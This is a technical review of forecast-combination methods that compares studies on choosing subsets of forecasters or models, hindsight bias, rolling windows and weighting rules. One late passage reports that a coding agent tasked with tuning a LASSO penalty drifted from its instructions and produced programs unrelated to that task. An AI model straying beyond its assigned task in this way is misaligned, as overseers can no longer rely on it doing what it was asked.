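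Nine of the ten models added less when the other nine were already in the ensemble than they did on average across all subsets. Five of the ten made the full ensemble worse under the worst-score rule for missing forecasts, but only three did when the team ignored missing forecasts. A forecaster who dropped models on this basis would have dropped different ones depending on how they treated the gaps. The team also found that improvements to small subsets sometimes varied a great deal, which can make the average across all subsets unstable. The team calculated these results in hindsight and did not test whether the models that added most in one period also did so in the next.

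Ranking 13 members by what they add is less affected by luck than picking one of 8,192 subsets, but it does not show which members to combine. In the earlier example, members P and Q are identical and R is independent. Removing either P or Q improves the average, so both appear harmful. But removing both leaves only R, with nearly double the error variance of the original average, so it is safer to remove one member at a time and recalculate after each step.

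## Experiments that score every subset, then test the winner

Researchers with a fixed pool of members and a fixed record can score every subset. The average score of all subsets of one size is what a forecaster can expect from picking that many members at random. The best score is what a forecaster with perfect hindsight would have achieved. Some experiments stop there, while others also score the best-scoring subset in a separate test period.

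### Average accuracy as subsets grow

In an early study of size, *Averages of Forecasts*, Makridakis and Winkler found that larger simple averages were more accurate, using data from the M-competition, a contest between statistical methods on 1,001 economic time series. Armstrong (2001), in the handbook chapter *Combining Forecasts*, writes that five methods achieved most of the possible reduction in error and that adding more brought small gains. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts: A review and annotated bibliography*, attributes most of the improvement to the first two or three methods. Hindsight does not affect the curve of error against size, because the methods made their forecasts without seeing the outcomes and the error is averaged over many combinations instead of taken from the best one.

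Both descriptions fit a formula that follows from the error of a simple average. Over all subsets of size k in a pool,

average mean squared error = (members' average mean squared error) / k + (1 − 1/k) × (average product of two members' errors).

This is exact for any pool, however much the members differ in accuracy or correlation. The average product cannot exceed the members' average squared error, so the curve cannot rise as k grows. Its shape is also the same for every pool. Two members give half the reduction that an unlimited number of similar members would give, three give two-thirds and five give 80%.

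Armstrong describes a study by Batchelor and Dua that lets us check the formula. Combining the forecasts of any two of 22 economists reduced the mean squared error by an average of 9.2%, and combining ten reduced it by 16.4%. Given the 9.2% reduction for two forecasts, the formula predicts a 16.6% reduction for ten.

For simple averages and squared error, then, the curve must fall. This means that a forecaster who knows nothing about the members should combine many of them, but it is not evidence against choosing a small subset carefully. In the earlier pool of D, E, F and G, the average mean squared error falls from 88.3 for one member to 51.5 for two, 39.2 for three and 33.1 for four, yet the best subset is the pair F and G, with an error of 22.

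### How good the best subset looks in hindsight

Ashton and Ashton (1985), in *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts*, scored every subset of the 13 managers and sales staff who forecast advertising pages at *Time*. Each person made 42 forecasts of a year's total from figures for the first, second or third quarter of a year between 1965 and 1978. The researchers shuffled the cases and hid the years. The table gives the mean absolute error of the subsets' simple averages, as a percentage of the actual number of pages.

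| People combined | Number of subsets | Best subset | Average subset | Worst subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 3.85% | 10.52% | 20.24% |
| 2 | 78 | 3.79% | 8.89% | 17.46% |
| 4 | 715 | 3.65% | 7.89% | 13.48% |
| 8 | 1,287 | 4.73% | 7.38% | 10.40% |
| 13 | 1 | 7.19% | 7.19% | 7.19% |

The best four people had about half the error of the full group. Most of that advantage came from knowing who was good, because the best person alone had an error of 3.85% and adding three colleagues reduced it by only 0.2 percentage points. Ashton and Ashton chose and scored these subsets on the same 42 forecasts, so the "best" column shows subsets picked after the results were known. Some of the advantage would probably have carried over to new forecasts, since individual errors ranged from 3.85% to 20.24%, which seems too wide to be mostly luck.

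The study also tested weights based on knowledge other than the 42 errors. An executive who had worked with the forecasters for six to eight years ranked them by how accurate they were likely to be. Weights based on that ranking reduced the full group's error from 7.19% to 5.73%, most of the reduction achieved by weights based on the actual errors, which brought it down to 5.48%. But weights based on the forecasters' rank in the company did worse than equal weights.

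Hibon and Evgeniou (2005) found the same near-tie on a much larger scale in *To combine or not to combine*, which used the 3,003 series of the M3 competition. When they picked the winners after seeing the outcomes, the best single forecasts were, on average across the series, as accurate as the best combinations. They point out that this has no practical value, because nobody can identify either winner before the outcomes are known.

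They then chose among single methods and among combinations, using a simple criterion meant for use before the outcomes are known. The combinations it selected were significantly more accurate than the single methods it selected, and their accuracy varied less. Combining was safer because a poor choice raised the error less. In the *Time* forecasts, for example, the worst person had an error of 20.24%, compared with 13.48% for the worst group of four.

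### A pair of dispersion models

Dispersion models predict how smoke, gas or radioactive material will spread through the air. *Advanced: Ensemble Reduction Techniques*, a tutorial from the US weather and oceans agency NOAA, teaches users to reduce an ensemble of such models by exhaustive search. Its example has five runs of one model, each with different weather data. The user averages every pair, trio and larger group of runs, scores each average against measured concentrations, and keeps the group with the lowest mean squared error. The user then compares that group's average with the average of all five runs.

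The search selected runs 1 and 5. Their average did about as well as, or better than, the average of all five runs on six performance metrics. But the comparison used the same measurements as the search. The search minimized squared error and included the full ensemble as a candidate, so the winning pair could not have done worse on that metric. The other five metrics provide a slightly stronger test, though a pair that fits one set of measurements well is likely to score well on several related metrics. The study is a teaching exercise and has no test period.

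The winning pair also seems to conflict with the tutorial's reason for reducing ensembles. NOAA warns that several runs based on the same weather data may give too much weight to that data's mistakes. Runs 1 and 5 both used weather data from the same model, WRF, though at different resolutions and with different treatments of the air near the ground. The search selected neither of the two runs that used other sources. Runs with a common source may still complement each other, or the pair may just have suited this set of measurements. Telling these explanations apart would require a second release of material in different weather.

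### Ten members out of 40 for El Niño

El Niño is a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather around the world. Ganji, Naisipour and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation of CNN Ensemble Results for Enhanced Long-Term Prediction*, used a 40-member neural-network ensemble that forecasts sea surface temperature there up to 23 months ahead. For each target season and each number of months ahead, they compared the members with observations from 1986–2017 and ranked them by root mean square error and by correlation. They combined the top five from each ranking, giving double weight to any member in both top fives. They also report results for each top five separately.

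Averaged over the seasons, the top five by correlation exceeded the full ensemble's correlation by about 0.02 at one month ahead and 0.43 at 23 months ahead. The top five by error had a root mean square error about 23% lower than the full ensemble's at both lead times.

Ganji and colleagues state that they used the same years to choose the members and to score the result. They also settled on ten members by comparing different sizes on these data. They call the work a proof of concept and leave finding good members in advance to later research.

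The gain at 23 months is large, from a correlation of about 0.25 to 0.68, but luck could produce something similar because there are only 32 years to compare for a given season. Suppose 40 forecasts have no skill and are independent of each other. If a forecaster picks the five with the highest correlations over 32 independent years, their average will typically have a correlation of about 0.55 over those years. The average of all 40 would have a correlation near zero, so the apparent gain would be larger than the one in the study. The real members surely resembled each other, which leaves less room for luck, and some may have been better than others, but the results are not enough to determine how much of the gain is real.

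Ganji and colleagues tested the improvement in correlation for significance, and for forecasts more than 12 months ahead it was significant in over 85% of the combinations of season and horizon. However, the tests compared the best members with the full ensemble on the same years used to select those members. A valid test would have to account for that search, as White's reality check does. The paper's conclusion that the method is ready for operational forecasting therefore goes well beyond its evidence.

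For forecasts one month ahead, the error fell by almost a quarter while the correlation barely changed, which suggests that selection mainly corrected the size of the predicted temperature swings. If the full ensemble gets that size wrong in a similar way each year, selection could help in later years too. But a forecaster might also fix the problem by rescaling the full ensemble, without dropping any members.

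### American disease forecasts: the effect of size

In *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, Fox and colleagues go further by choosing subsets in one period and scoring them in a later one. They did this for five targets, each with its own pool, and scored every subset of the four smaller pools. For influenza-like illness, which had the largest pool, they scored a random 1,000 subsets of each size from 3 to 20 and every subset of the other sizes, for a total of 18,553 out of 8,388,607 possible subsets.

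They averaged the members' probabilities for influenza-like illness, but for the other four targets they took the median of the members' forecasts at each probability level. The algebra of simple averages is therefore only a rough guide to their results.

The average forecast performance across all subsets of a given size improved as the size increased, in line with Makridakis and Winkler and with Becker and colleagues' European results. Every subset with more than three members beat the baseline, which for most targets assumed no change from the latest observation. This finding doesn't depend on choosing a subset, so it has no selection bias.

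Beyond that size, the average score improved slowly, while the differences between subsets shrank quickly. For influenza hospital admissions, going from four members to seven improved the average score by 2% and reduced the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the scores, by 56.5%. Fox and colleagues conclude that larger ensembles perform more predictably, and they advise organizers to aim for at least four validated models.

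Much of the drop in spread comes from the small pool, though. It had only eight members, so any two subsets of seven share six members and can hardly differ much. If a subset's score were simply the average of its members' scores, going from four to seven members out of eight would reduce the standard deviation between subsets by 62%, close to the observed drop in the interquartile range. With a very large pool, the same step would reduce it by only 24%. An organizer who is recruiting new teams is drawing from a very large pool and should expect a smaller gain in predictability than the study found.

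### American disease forecasts: choosing in one period, scoring in the next

For each subset size, Fox and colleagues used scores from the training period to choose one subset by ranking members and another by ranking subsets. They then scored both choices in the test period, along with the other subsets of the same size.

The training period for COVID-19 cases and deaths ran from November 2020 to November 2021. For COVID-19 hospital admissions, it was much shorter, from February to May 2022. Each week provides many comparisons because it includes forecasts for many states and several horizons, although errors in neighbouring states are probably related.

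The table shows the test-period results from the appendix to *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*. The two middle columns give the share of same-size subsets that each choice matched or beat, across all sizes. The last column gives the average improvement from ranking subsets instead of individual members.

| Target | Members | Subsets scored | Ranking members | Ranking subsets | Improvement |
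|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 7 | 127 | 33.1% | 70.9% | 11.9% |
| COVID-19 admissions | 11 | 2,047 | 87.2% | 89.0% | 1.5% |
| COVID-19 deaths | 10 | 1,023 | 64.1% | 82.6% | 1.3% |
| Influenza admissions | 8 | 255 | 71.8% | 97.3% | 8.1% |
| Influenza-like illness | 23 | 18,553 | 61.8% | 99.7% | 8.1% |

Averaged over the five targets, ranking subsets beat a random choice 87.9% of the time, and ranking members did so 63% of the time. Ranking subsets improved the score by an average of 6.1% over ranking members. It did at least as well in 44 of the 49 combinations of target and subset size where the two methods could differ. Those 44 results are far from independent, because subsets of neighbouring sizes overlap and are scored on the same test data, so it is safer to treat the experiment as five tests, one per target.

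For COVID-19 admissions and deaths, the gain was under 2%, and at some subset sizes ranking subsets did up to 3.6% worse than ranking members. Nearly all of the 6.1% gain came from the other three targets.

The weakest result is for COVID-19 cases, where ranking members matched or beat only 42 of the 127 subsets. A random choice would match or beat about 67 on average, counting itself, so the training scores were misleading. One likely reason is that the test period began on 15 November 2021, shortly before the Omicron variant caused a wave unlike anything in the training data. That cannot fully explain the result, because ranking subsets used the same training data and still beat most of the alternatives. The individually best models may also have made similar errors, as D and E did in the earlier example, in which case combining them would have offered little protection against those errors.

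The result for influenza-like illness shows that the search does not have to cover every subset. At sizes 11 and 12, Fox and colleagues sampled 1,000 of about 1.35 million subsets, so they almost certainly missed the best one. Across all sizes, the subsets they chose still matched or beat 99.7% of the sampled subsets in three later influenza seasons.

### Four members against the published ensemble

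Fox and colleagues also compared their choices with the forecasting hubs' published ensembles. The hub ensembles combined an average of 15 models for COVID-19 cases, 17 for COVID-19 admissions, 19 for deaths, 21 for influenza admissions and 23 for influenza-like illness. An ensemble of four members chosen by ranking subsets performed about as well. Adding more members chosen this way often made the forecast worse.

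This result is useful to an organizer with little money because it suggests that four good models can forecast as well as about 20. It does not show that a smaller ensemble is more accurate. The experiment also gave the four members two advantages that a forecaster at the time would not have had.

Models had to submit at least 90% of the forecasts in the test period as well as the training period. In November 2021, nobody could have known which teams would still be submitting the following summer, and for most targets participation fell considerably. A forecaster who chose four models then might have lost one or two of them. The published ensembles had to use whatever forecasts arrived each week. The influenza-like illness pool avoids this problem because its teams submitted all their forecasts retrospectively. The 90% rule should not much affect the comparison between ranking members and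 ranking subsets, since both methods chose from the same models.

The team also singled out size four after seeing how every size performed in the test period, although it used only training data to decide which four models to combine. The risk from this hindsight seems modest because the pattern was similar across several targets, but a strict test would have fixed the size in advance or chosen it on the training data.

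### Thirty models for each of 2,426 series

In *Another look at forecast selection and combination*, Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos (2018) also separated choosing a subset from scoring it, and ranking subsets did badly in their experiment. They call combining a chosen subset "forecast pooling". Their members were 30 versions of exponential smoothing, with different assumptions about trend, seasonality and error. They applied all 30 to 2,426 series: monthly data from the M3 competition, American inventories, weekly sales of a British manufacturer's products and daily sales at an American supermarket chain.

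The last 36 periods of each series were kept for testing. Most of the methods used errors in the 36 periods before that to choose or weight the members. Each forecast covered 18 periods, and starting one at every possible point in a block gave 19 overlapping forecasts per block.

The simplest methods ranked the members and kept the top quarter or the top half. Both cut-offs are arbitrary, so the team also proposed a rule that finds one automatically:

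1. Sort the members from the lowest validation error to the highest.
2. Calculate how much the error rises from each member to the next.
3. Add members in order until a rise is unusually large, by the rule that box plots use to mark outliers: more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile of the rises so far.
4. Combine the members before that jump.

Suppose five members have errors of 10.0, 10.2, 10.5, 10.6 and 13.0. The first three rises are at most 0.3 and the last is 2.4, so the rule keeps the first four members. Kourentzes and colleagues call such clusters of similar members "forecast islands".

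They also tested the subset with the best simple average. Thirty members form more than a billion subsets, so the team drew random samples of 50,000 subsets. The table gives the error in the test period relative to that of a single model chosen by an information criterion. "Weighted" means that each member's weight is inversely proportional to its squared error in the validation period.

| Method | M3 | Inventories | Manufacturer | Supermarket | All series |
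|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single member | 0.991 | 1.016 | 1.009 | 1.019 | 1.006 |
| All members, equal weights | 1.033 | 1.077 | 1.019 | 1.041 | 1.040 |
| All members, weighted | 0.955 | 1.020 | 1.002 | 1.021 | 0.991 |
| Best subset, equal weights | 0.991 | 1.033 | 1.041 | 1.037 | 1.017 |
| Top quarter, weighted | 0.966 | 0.991 | 1.002 | 0.994 | 0.983 |
| Top half, weighted | 0.958 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.007 | 0.983 |
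| Islands, weighted | 0.967 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 1.005 | 0.987 |

Dropping poor members improved forecasts overall, but only by about 1% when the members were already weighted by past accuracy. On the M3 series, keeping every member and weighting by past accuracy worked best. When the weights came from the information criterion instead, choosing a subset made almost no difference, because those weights were already close to zero for unsuitable models. This fits the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, in which leaving networks out worked about as well as weighting them all.

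Dropping members was also more likely to help with this pool because it included seasonal models even for series that weren't seasonal, so some members were bound to be unsuitable. Kourentzes and colleagues argue that such pools are common in business, where forecasting software offers a fixed list of methods that often suit the data poorly.

The best subset beat the simple average of all 30 members but lost to the best single member, and it came last when the methods were ranked series by series. Its comparison with the top quarter is not entirely fair, because the best subset's members were weighted equally and the top quarter's were not. Weighting alone reduced the full ensemble's relative error from 1.040 to 0.991. But weighting probably matters less within the top quarter, whose members had similar validation errors, so ranking members still seems to have worked better than ranking subsets.

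The most likely reason for the contrast with Fox and colleagues is the amount of data behind each choice. For their four smaller pools, Fox and colleagues chose from at most 462 subsets of a given size and judged each one on forecasts for many states, dates and horizons. Kourentzes and colleagues made a separate choice for every series, from tens of thousands of subsets, using 36 observations. With so many candidates and so little data, much of the winner's score is due to luck. Ranking 30 members on the same 36 observations is also uncertain, but it involves only 30 scores, and a mistake about one member matters little when the top seven or 15 are averaged. Wang, Kang and Li likewise found little advantage in considering whole combinations in their trimming experiments, which also relied on very short records.

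## Rolling tests on economic surveys: how much history to use

By the end of 2016, a quarterly survey that began in 1999 had produced only about 70 verifiable forecasts of annual growth, and the economy had changed a great deal over those years. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, describes such changes as widespread in economic data and cites the Great Recession and the COVID-19 pandemic as examples. Someone combining the survey's forecasts can respond by choosing a new subset of its members each quarter based on a rolling window of the most recent W verified forecasts, but it is difficult to decide how large W should be.

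### The window trade-off

A short window follows changes in members' quality but measures that quality imprecisely. If a member's errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, the variance of a single squared error is twice the square of the true mean squared error. Averaging W squared errors divides that variance by W, so the relative standard error of the measured mean squared error is √(2/W).

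The last column of the table compares two such members, one with a true mean squared error 50% higher than the other's. It gives the chance that the better member also has the better score over the window.

| Window W (quarters) | Relative standard error | Chance that the better member scores better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 60% |
| 8 | 50% | 71% |
| 20 | 32% | 81% |
| 40 | 22% | 90% |

With a two-quarter window, the comparison is only a little better than tossing a coin.

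A long window includes errors from a time when the member may have been better or worse. Suppose a member's true mean squared error drifts at random, typically by a fraction d of its level each quarter. The noise in a window of W quarters adds 2/W to the relative variance of the estimate, and the drift adds roughly d²W/3. The total is smallest when W is about 2.4/d. The best window is therefore about 24 quarters if the mean squared error typically changes by 10% a quarter, and about five if it changes by 50%. For two quarters to be best, it would have to change by more than 100% a quarter, which seems implausible for professional economists.

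### When a member's errors persist

Two recent errors can be much more useful if errors persist. Suppose a member's errors have a long-run standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ between one quarter and the next. In the simplest model of persistence, after an error of e the expected squared error in the next quarter is

ρ²e² + (1 − ρ²)σ².

With ρ = 0.8, a member's next forecast has an expected squared error of 0.36σ² if its last error was zero and 2.92σ² if its last error was 2σ. The second is about eight times as large, even though the two members are equally accurate in the long run. If errors were independent, both would have an expected squared error of σ², and the last error would not help in choosing between them.

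Forecast errors in economic surveys are likely to persist, for two reasons. First, *Corrected Forecast Combinations* cites research showing that the average forecast in a survey tends to react too little to news, so an average that was too optimistic last quarter will probably be too optimistic again. Second, annual growth rates overlap. Growth in the year to June and growth in the year to September share nine months, so a surprise in those months affects both errors.

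If the whole survey has been too optimistic, the members with the smallest recent errors will mostly be the pessimists. Choosing them helps while the optimism lasts, but mainly because it corrects an error that all members share, and the pessimists may have no special skill.

### Every average of up to six economists

The European Central Bank began its Survey of Professional Forecasters in 1999. The simple average of its forecasts is a hard benchmark to beat. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (Ren and Wang, 2025) cites a 2013 study by Genre and others as evidence that equal weights work consistently well across periods, variables and forecast horizons.

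Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, tried to beat that average for growth in euro-area GDP. They took the 23 economists who had answered most often and filled in missing forecasts with a statistical filter. The first five forecasts served only for training, which left 65 forecast dates from late 2000 to the end of 2016. On each date they did the following:

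1. Form the simple average of every subset of one to six members, 145,498 averages in all.
2. Calculate each average's error over the last W quarters.
3. Use the subset with the lowest error for the current forecast.
4. Move forward one quarter and repeat.

The limit of six reduces the search to less than 2% of the 8.4 million possible subsets. The table shows the root mean square error over the 65 dates, in percentage points of growth. The p-value is the chance of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the chosen subsets and the simple average of all 23 were really equally accurate.

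| Window (quarters) | Error | Members chosen, on average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 1.3 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 1.47 | 1.7 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 1.44 | 1.8 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 1.48 | 1.7 | 0.41 |
| Chosen from past data each quarter | 1.38 | 1.4 | 0.11 |
| None (simple average of all 23) | 1.50 | 23 | – |

Every window beat the simple average, and the two-quarter window also beat the economist who was best in hindsight, whose error was 1.40. But none of the results is significant at the 5% level. The two-quarter window's p-value of 0.07 is the lowest of 16, one for each window that Diebold and Shin tried, so it understates the role of luck. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, developed tests for cases where the result may depend on the researcher's choice of window.

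Diebold and Shin also used past data to choose the window W each quarter, from one quarter up to 40, which removes the hindsight from the choice. The chosen window was usually about two quarters, and the error was 1.38. However, 65 overlapping forecasts are still too few to establish an 8% improvement.

### Errors that nobody could have known

The results for short windows have a more serious weakness, because the experiment chose among forecasts using errors that were not yet known when the economists answered. In the first quarter of 2007, the latest published GDP figure was for the third quarter of 2006, so the bank asked for growth from then to the third quarter of 2007. The window for choosing among those answers ended with the quarter just before the target. A two-quarter window therefore contained the errors for the first and second quarters of 2007, but at the time of the survey the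 first quarter was still in progress and the second had not begun.

Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026), in *From Many Models, One*, state the general rule that someone forecasting h periods ahead can use only the errors of forecasts made at least h periods earlier. By that standard, Diebold and Shin's windows end three quarters too late. Of the 20 outcomes in a full 20-quarter window, 17 had been published by the time of the survey. None of the outcomes in the two- and three-quarter windows had been published, and those windows had the lowest errors, 1.36 and 1.37. Diebold and Shin describe the version that chooses its window from the data as "completely ex ante", but it also relied mostly on quarters whose outcomes were not yet available.

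By August 2007, when the second-quarter figure came out, official figures already covered three of the four quarters in the growth rate. A forecaster who waited until then to combine the answers from the start of the year would have better information than a half-year-old survey.

This delay could greatly reduce the advantage of the two-quarter window in real use. Under the persistence formula, if ρ = 0.8 and the latest known error is four quarters old, its correlation with the coming error is only 0.8⁴, or 0.41. A member whose last known error was 2σ then has an expected squared error 1.8 times that of a member whose last known error was zero, compared with eight times without the delay. The 20-quarter result, 1.44, is a better guide to what a forecaster might have achieved, although it also depends partly on outcomes that were unavailable at the time and on GDP figures that the statistical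 office later revised.

### Ranking members did as well as ranking subsets

Diebold and Shin also ranked individual economists by their errors over the last 20 quarters and averaged the forecasts of the few with the lowest errors. The table compares this method with ranking subsets of economists over the same window.

| Members combined | Ranking members | Ranking subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
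| 2 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 1.43 | 1.42 |
| Size chosen from the data, up to 6 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

Scoring tens of thousands of combinations did not help, whereas ranking subsets did better in the American epidemic forecasts. There are 8,855 ways to choose four economists out of 23, and 20 overlapping quarters are far too few to measure which economists offset one another's errors. Diebold and Shin had expected scoring whole averages to work better because it directly targets the quantity of interest.

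Fixing the number of economists in advance, at any size from two to six, worked better than choosing it from the data. When the size was not fixed, the search combined fewer than two economists on average. One economist is more likely to have a lucky run over 20 quarters than an average of four, because averaging removes some of the luck as well as some of the error. A search for the lowest past error therefore tends to produce groups that are too small, and setting a minimum size is a simple way to prevent this.

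### Selecting with LASSO, then averaging

The idea of averaging a small subset came from a more elaborate method in the same paper, Diebold and Shin's "partially egalitarian LASSO". Ordinary LASSO drops some members and pulls the weights of the rest towards zero, but experience with simple averages suggests pulling them towards equality. Diebold and Shin's method first uses LASSO to pick the members, then moves the weights of the k remaining members towards 1/k.

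Both steps need a penalty that sets how strongly they act. The team ran the 65-date experiment with 200 different penalties and reported the one with the lowest error on those same dates. The resulting 1.40 therefore relies on hindsight. Some penalty would have worked well, but nobody in 2000 could have known which one.

Hindsight alone does not explain the improvement, because other methods had the same advantage without improving. Even with the best penalty, ridge regression had an error of 1.51 and ordinary LASSO 1.52. A version of ridge that pulls all 23 weights towards equality did best with the strongest penalty available, which reproduced the average of all the economists. The two-step method did best when it kept about three economists and weighted them equally.

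The selected economists changed over time. The one selected most often was included in 32 of the 65 quarters. The most accurate economist over the whole period was included in 27 quarters, and the second least accurate was included in 25, mostly after the Great Recession. Five of the 23 economists were never included. Once selected, an economist usually stayed in for several quarters. This pattern fits members whose errors persist for a while better than it fits a fixed group of experts.

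### The same rules after 2016

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, tested the rules on 36 further quarters, from 2017 to 2025. The table gives errors relative to the simple average of the 23 economists' forecasts in each period.

| Rule | 2000–2016 | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best subset, 20-quarter window | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Best subset, window chosen from data | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |
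| LASSO then average, penalty from 2000–2016 | 0.930 | 1.065 | 1.214 |
| Most accurate economist of 2000–2016 | 0.933 | 1.005 | 1.040 |

Both subset rules had a relative error of 0.974, which is 2.6% lower than the simple average's error. The methods that depended on hindsight lost their whole advantage. The LASSO method did clearly worse than the simple average when it used the penalty that had looked best in the first period, and the economist who had forecast best in the first period was ordinary in the second.

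The four quarters of 2020, when the pandemic began, account for about 87% of the simple average's total squared error. Its root mean square error was 2.98 percentage points over all 36 quarters but 1.12 without those four. When they are left out, the 20-quarter rule improves on the average by 7%, while the rule with the data-chosen window, which was the better of the two before 2017, is 2% worse than the average. None of these differences from the average is statistically significant.

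Small changes in the data also made a large difference. Shin rebuilt the dataset with the GDP figures available in 2026 and filled the gaps in the survey again. The growth figures for the original period changed by only 0.08 percentage points on average. In that period, the 20-quarter rule's relative error rose from 0.954 to 0.994, which leaves almost no advantage, while the data-chosen window's relative error fell from 0.916 to 0.860. When thousands of candidates have nearly the same score, a tiny revision can change which one scores best.

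The survey also has gaps. For the later years, Shin filled in the missing forecasts of economists who had stopped answering with the average of those who still did. Some of the 23 members were then copies of that average, so any subset that includes them is closer to the benchmark, which may hide both gains and losses. According to *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), institutions usually average whatever forecasts arrive. Methods that estimate weights over a rolling window treat the panel as fixed and can become unstable when people join or leave.

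### What 661 automated experiments found

Shin mainly asked whether researchers can make an AI agent's search for better methods transparent enough to audit, and used the survey as a test case. Diebold and Shin had left open how to set the LASSO penalty without hindsight, so Shin gave this problem to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 4.6. The agent repeatedly edited a forecasting program, ran it on the 65 dates up to 2016, and kept the change if the error fell. Over three separate searches, the agent ran 661 experiments in total. Shin assembled the data for 2017–2025 only after the searches had ended.

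| Search | Experiments | 2000–2016 | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three programs looked better than they later proved to be because of selection bias in the choice of programs. Each program used only earlier periods to make each forecast, but the agent had judged hundreds of programs on the same 65 dates and kept those that did well on them.

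The third search shows how this happens. Two simpler programs that the agent had passed through on the way scored about 0.87 on the original dates, and later 1.005 and 1.020. The agent then added further refinements, including a blend with a second regression method. The score on the original dates improved to 0.808, but the later relative error rose to 1.089. (On the rebuilt dataset it was 0.962 over all 36 quarters and 1.205 without 2020, so the result is sensitive to the data as well.)

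The other two programs held up better, despite some odd choices. After trying powers from 2 to 20, the first search chose to weight each member by the inverse of its error over the last two quarters, raised to the 14th power. Under that rule, a member whose recent error is 10% smaller than another's gets more than four times the weight, other things being equal.

Most of the second program's success came from correcting for recent error rather than from choosing members. The program took the median forecast of the best-ranked economists and subtracted 80% of the latest error. Without that correction, its relative error in 2017–2025 was 0.990 instead of 0.811. This supports the idea that short windows work mainly by correcting an error that the whole survey shares. A forecaster could apply the same correction to the full ensemble without dropping any members. However, the agent's instructions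 allowed it to use the outcome of the quarter just before the target, so the correction also relies on a figure that did not yet exist when the economists answered.

In the logged experiments, the agent also drifted from its task. Its instructions were not to combine the LASSO method with others, but also to try more radical approaches if it got stuck, and two of the three final programs had little to do with setting a penalty. Shin adds that the language model's training data might have included information about the economy after 2016, so even the later test may not be entirely out of sample.

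### Keeping every model that might be the best

A search for the single best subset picks one even when the evidence for it is weak. Samuels and Sekkel (2013), in *Forecasting with Many Models*, avoided this by applying the model confidence set to individual members. At each date, they dropped the members that the test ruled out based on the last 20 quarters and averaged the rest. If those quarters provide too little evidence to tell the members apart, the test drops few of them and the result stays close to the full ensemble.

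Their pool contained 126 small models of the American economy. Each predicted a variable from its own past values and one other series, such as housing starts or an interest rate. They compared their method with the simpler rule of always keeping the best 10% of models. The table gives the mean squared error of forecasts of GDP growth one year ahead.

| Period | All 126 models | Best 10% | Confidence set |
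|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1974 to 2010 | 4.50 | 3.80 | 3.01 |
| Up to 1984 | 9.39 | 7.26 | 3.88 |
| 1985 to mid-2007 | 2.25 | 2.02 | 1.94 |

Over the whole period, trimming by confidence set cut the mean squared error by a third, or to a relative error of 0.82 on the scale used for the European survey. That is a much larger gain than any subset rule achieved on the European survey. Most of the gain came from before 1985. In the calmer period that followed, the economy had little predictable variation and all the models predicted it about equally well, and the relative error was 0.93.

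The confidence set's advantage over the simpler rule was less consistent. Keeping the best 10% of models worked slightly better than the confidence set for industrial production, employment and housing starts, and slightly worse for inflation. Samuels and Sekkel also chose both cut-offs after comparing results on the same data. That choice matters more for the simpler rule, which gave large gains only if it dropped at least 80% of the models, while the confidence set gave similar results over a wide range of thresholds.

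Their simulations help explain why trimming improved the American models' forecasts more than the European economists' forecasts. When 50 simulated predictors were independent and equally useful, trimming by confidence set made no difference. When a few were useful and most were nearly worthless, it reduced the mean squared error by up to 17%, or 31% if the predictors shared common influences. A pool of 126 models with one predictor each will contain many weak members, while a panel of professional economists who read the same news and can see one another's forecasts probably contains few.

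### Whether good members stay good

All of these methods assume that past accuracy is some guide to future accuracy. In *Persistence in forecasting performance and conditional combination strategies*, Aiolfi and Timmermann (2006) tested this for models of economic variables in the G7 countries and found strong persistence among both the best and the worst models. One way to measure persistence is to sort models by past accuracy and count how often those in the top quarter are still there in the next period, which would be 25% of the time if past accuracy were irrelevant.

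If poor members tend to stay poor, that is enough to justify dropping them, even if nobody can tell the good ones apart. Aiolfi and Timmermann's method sorts models into groups by past accuracy, averages the forecasts within each group, estimates a weight for each group average, and then moves those weights towards equality. The forecaster has to estimate only a few weights, and misranking one model has little effect.

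The finding does not extend to every field. In *Relative performance persistence of financial forecasting models and its economic implications*, Poddig, Baitinger and Fieberg applied the same approach to models that predict investment returns and found no persistence among the top-ranked ones. In Samuels and Sekkel's pool, by contrast, some models were never selected and a small group was selected often. Models based on housing and interest rate spreads were among those selected most often for forecasting economic activity.

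### Adjusting weights instead of choosing

A forecaster can also keep all members and adjust their weights after every new outcome. One such method, Hedge, gives each member a weight proportional to

exp(−η × total past loss),

where the loss is usually the squared error and η sets how quickly the weights respond. If two members have total losses of 10 and 12, η = 0.5 gives them weights of 73% and 27%, while η = 2 gives 98% and 2%. With η = 0 the result is the simple average. As η grows, it approaches a rule called Follow-the-Leader, which puts all the weight on the member with the lowest total loss so far. A variant called AdaHedge sets η from past results.

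Ballarin and colleagues tested these methods by forecasting American GDP growth one quarter ahead, over 48 quarters. Each pool had 1,000 neural networks of one type, which differed in their random starting values and, in some pools, their settings. The table shows results for the type of network that did best, as mean squared errors relative to a forecast of average past growth. The rolling-window method weights each member by the inverse of its recent mean squared error.

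| Combination | Networks with the same settings | Networks with varied settings |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.730 | 0.832 |
| Rolling-window weights | 0.727 | 0.802 |
| Follow-the-Leader | 0.587 | 0.465 |
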